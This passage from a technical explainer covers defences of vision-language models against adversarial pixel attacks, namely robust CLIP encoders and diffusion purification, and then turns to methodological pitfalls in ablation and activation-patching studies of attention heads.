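Replacing the encoder while the language model stays fixed comes closer to the test in the grey-card example. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust CLIP*. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder φ so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

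Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's features, the language model still gets roughly the input it was trained on, and the new encoder can replace the original in an existing VLM without further training. Pixel changes of at most 2/255 reduced LLaVA's captioning score almost to zero with the original encoder, but only to around half its usual level with the new one. The new encoder made captions of clean images somewhat worse.

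Only the encoder changed, so the result is strong evidence that the original encoder greatly amplified small pixel changes. It does not rule out a contribution from the language model. Pixel attacks reach the language model through the encoder, so a more robust encoder would also protect a language model that is too sensitive to small differences in its input. The remaining damage could come from either part. A complementary test would make the language model robust while keeping the original encoder.

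Later work on the same idea is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues (*Robust-LLaVA*, 2025) used encoders adversarially trained on a much larger scale and reported greater robustness. But they also trained the rest of the VLM to work with these encoders, so the encoder was not the only part that differed.

### A denoiser in front of a classifier

Researchers can also clean the image first, without changing the classifier. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, added random noise to an image containing an adversarial perturbation, used a diffusion model to remove the noise and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model's prior removes the perturbation too, because it assigns higher probability to images that resemble its training photographs.

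The cat-and-dog classifier from the discussion of fragile patterns shows how this works. If a measurement varies across natural images with variance s², and the added noise has variance σ², the best linear denoiser shrinks deviations from the average by a factor of

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The fragile measurement was about +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, so its variance is about 0.0001. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the denoiser multiplies this measurement by about 0.01, which shrinks the attacker's change from 0.02 to 0.0002. The visible measurement had a variance of about 2, so the denoiser keeps more than 99% of it. The prior thus removes changes in directions where photographs hardly vary. It also removes the useful part of the fragile pattern, so the classifier has to rely on the visible measurement.

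Diffusion-based purification proved less robust under better attacks than first reported. The added noise is different each time and the denoiser runs for many steps, so an attacker struggles to compute which pixel changes will do the most damage. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated these changes more accurately and averaged over many random draws. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images classified correctly fell from about 70% in the original evaluation to about 50%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had found a similar weakness in earlier defences, some of which also used generative models.

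About 50% is still far better than an ordinary classifier achieves under such attacks, so the prior helps. But as in the grey-card example, a prior can correct an error that it did not cause. An attack on the combined system can also make the denoiser fill in plausible but wrong details, which the classifier then identifies correctly. In that case, the defence would have turned an extraction error into a completion error.

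### Backup pathways, unnatural activity and order

Ablation underestimates a part's role if another part can take over. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied 32 "gaze heads", which attend to the object a model is about to name. When the researchers blocked nearly all other access to the image, the model still gave the expected answer in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads kept their access instead. The gaze heads were therefore almost sufficient. But blocking only the gaze heads left 88.2% of answers intact, because the information could also travel through intermediate tokens. Blocking those tokens as well reduced the figure to 2.6%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) warns that indiscriminate removal is an imprecise way to find causes when heads are redundant.

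Patching can also miss a pathway when other tokens supply a competing answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two designs. In the paired design, a conflicting picture remained in the image tokens, and patching the text tokens had almost no effect on some tasks. In the other, the researchers replaced the picture with noise or a black image and patched the text tokens in all layers, and the model answered correctly in at least 81% of natural cases. The text tokens had carried enough information for the answer, but the conflicting image tokens had outweighed it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' finding that text tokens have almost no effect may therefore hold only while the image tokens supply a competing answer.

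Interventions can also create activity that never occurs naturally. A head's attention weights normally add up to 100%. If a head gives 60% to the image and 40% to the text, halving its attention to the image, as Ortu and colleagues do, leaves a total of 70%. Their test on random heads shows that such totals do not generally change answers, which makes their result more convincing. Setting a unit to zero can be just as unnatural if the unit is rarely near zero, and the resulting error may come from the disturbance rather than the loss of information.

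The effect also depends on where and in what order researchers intervene. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last token, at most 1% of answers switched from the visible colour to the usual one, probably because later layers could still read the original colour from the untouched image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues changed many answers at the same position, but they kept the picture fixed and transferred the effect of a different question. In the steering experiments on InternVL2, adding the vector in layer 3 raised accuracy by more than three points, while adding it where the visible colour first overtook the usual one raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The best place to correct an error may therefore be far from where the error becomes visible.

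Blocking the intermediate tokens after the gaze heads makes the tokens look responsible for most of the loss. If the researchers had blocked the tokens first, the gaze heads might have looked responsible instead. Testing each pathway alone, both together, and in both orders would show how much each contributes and how much one can replace the other.
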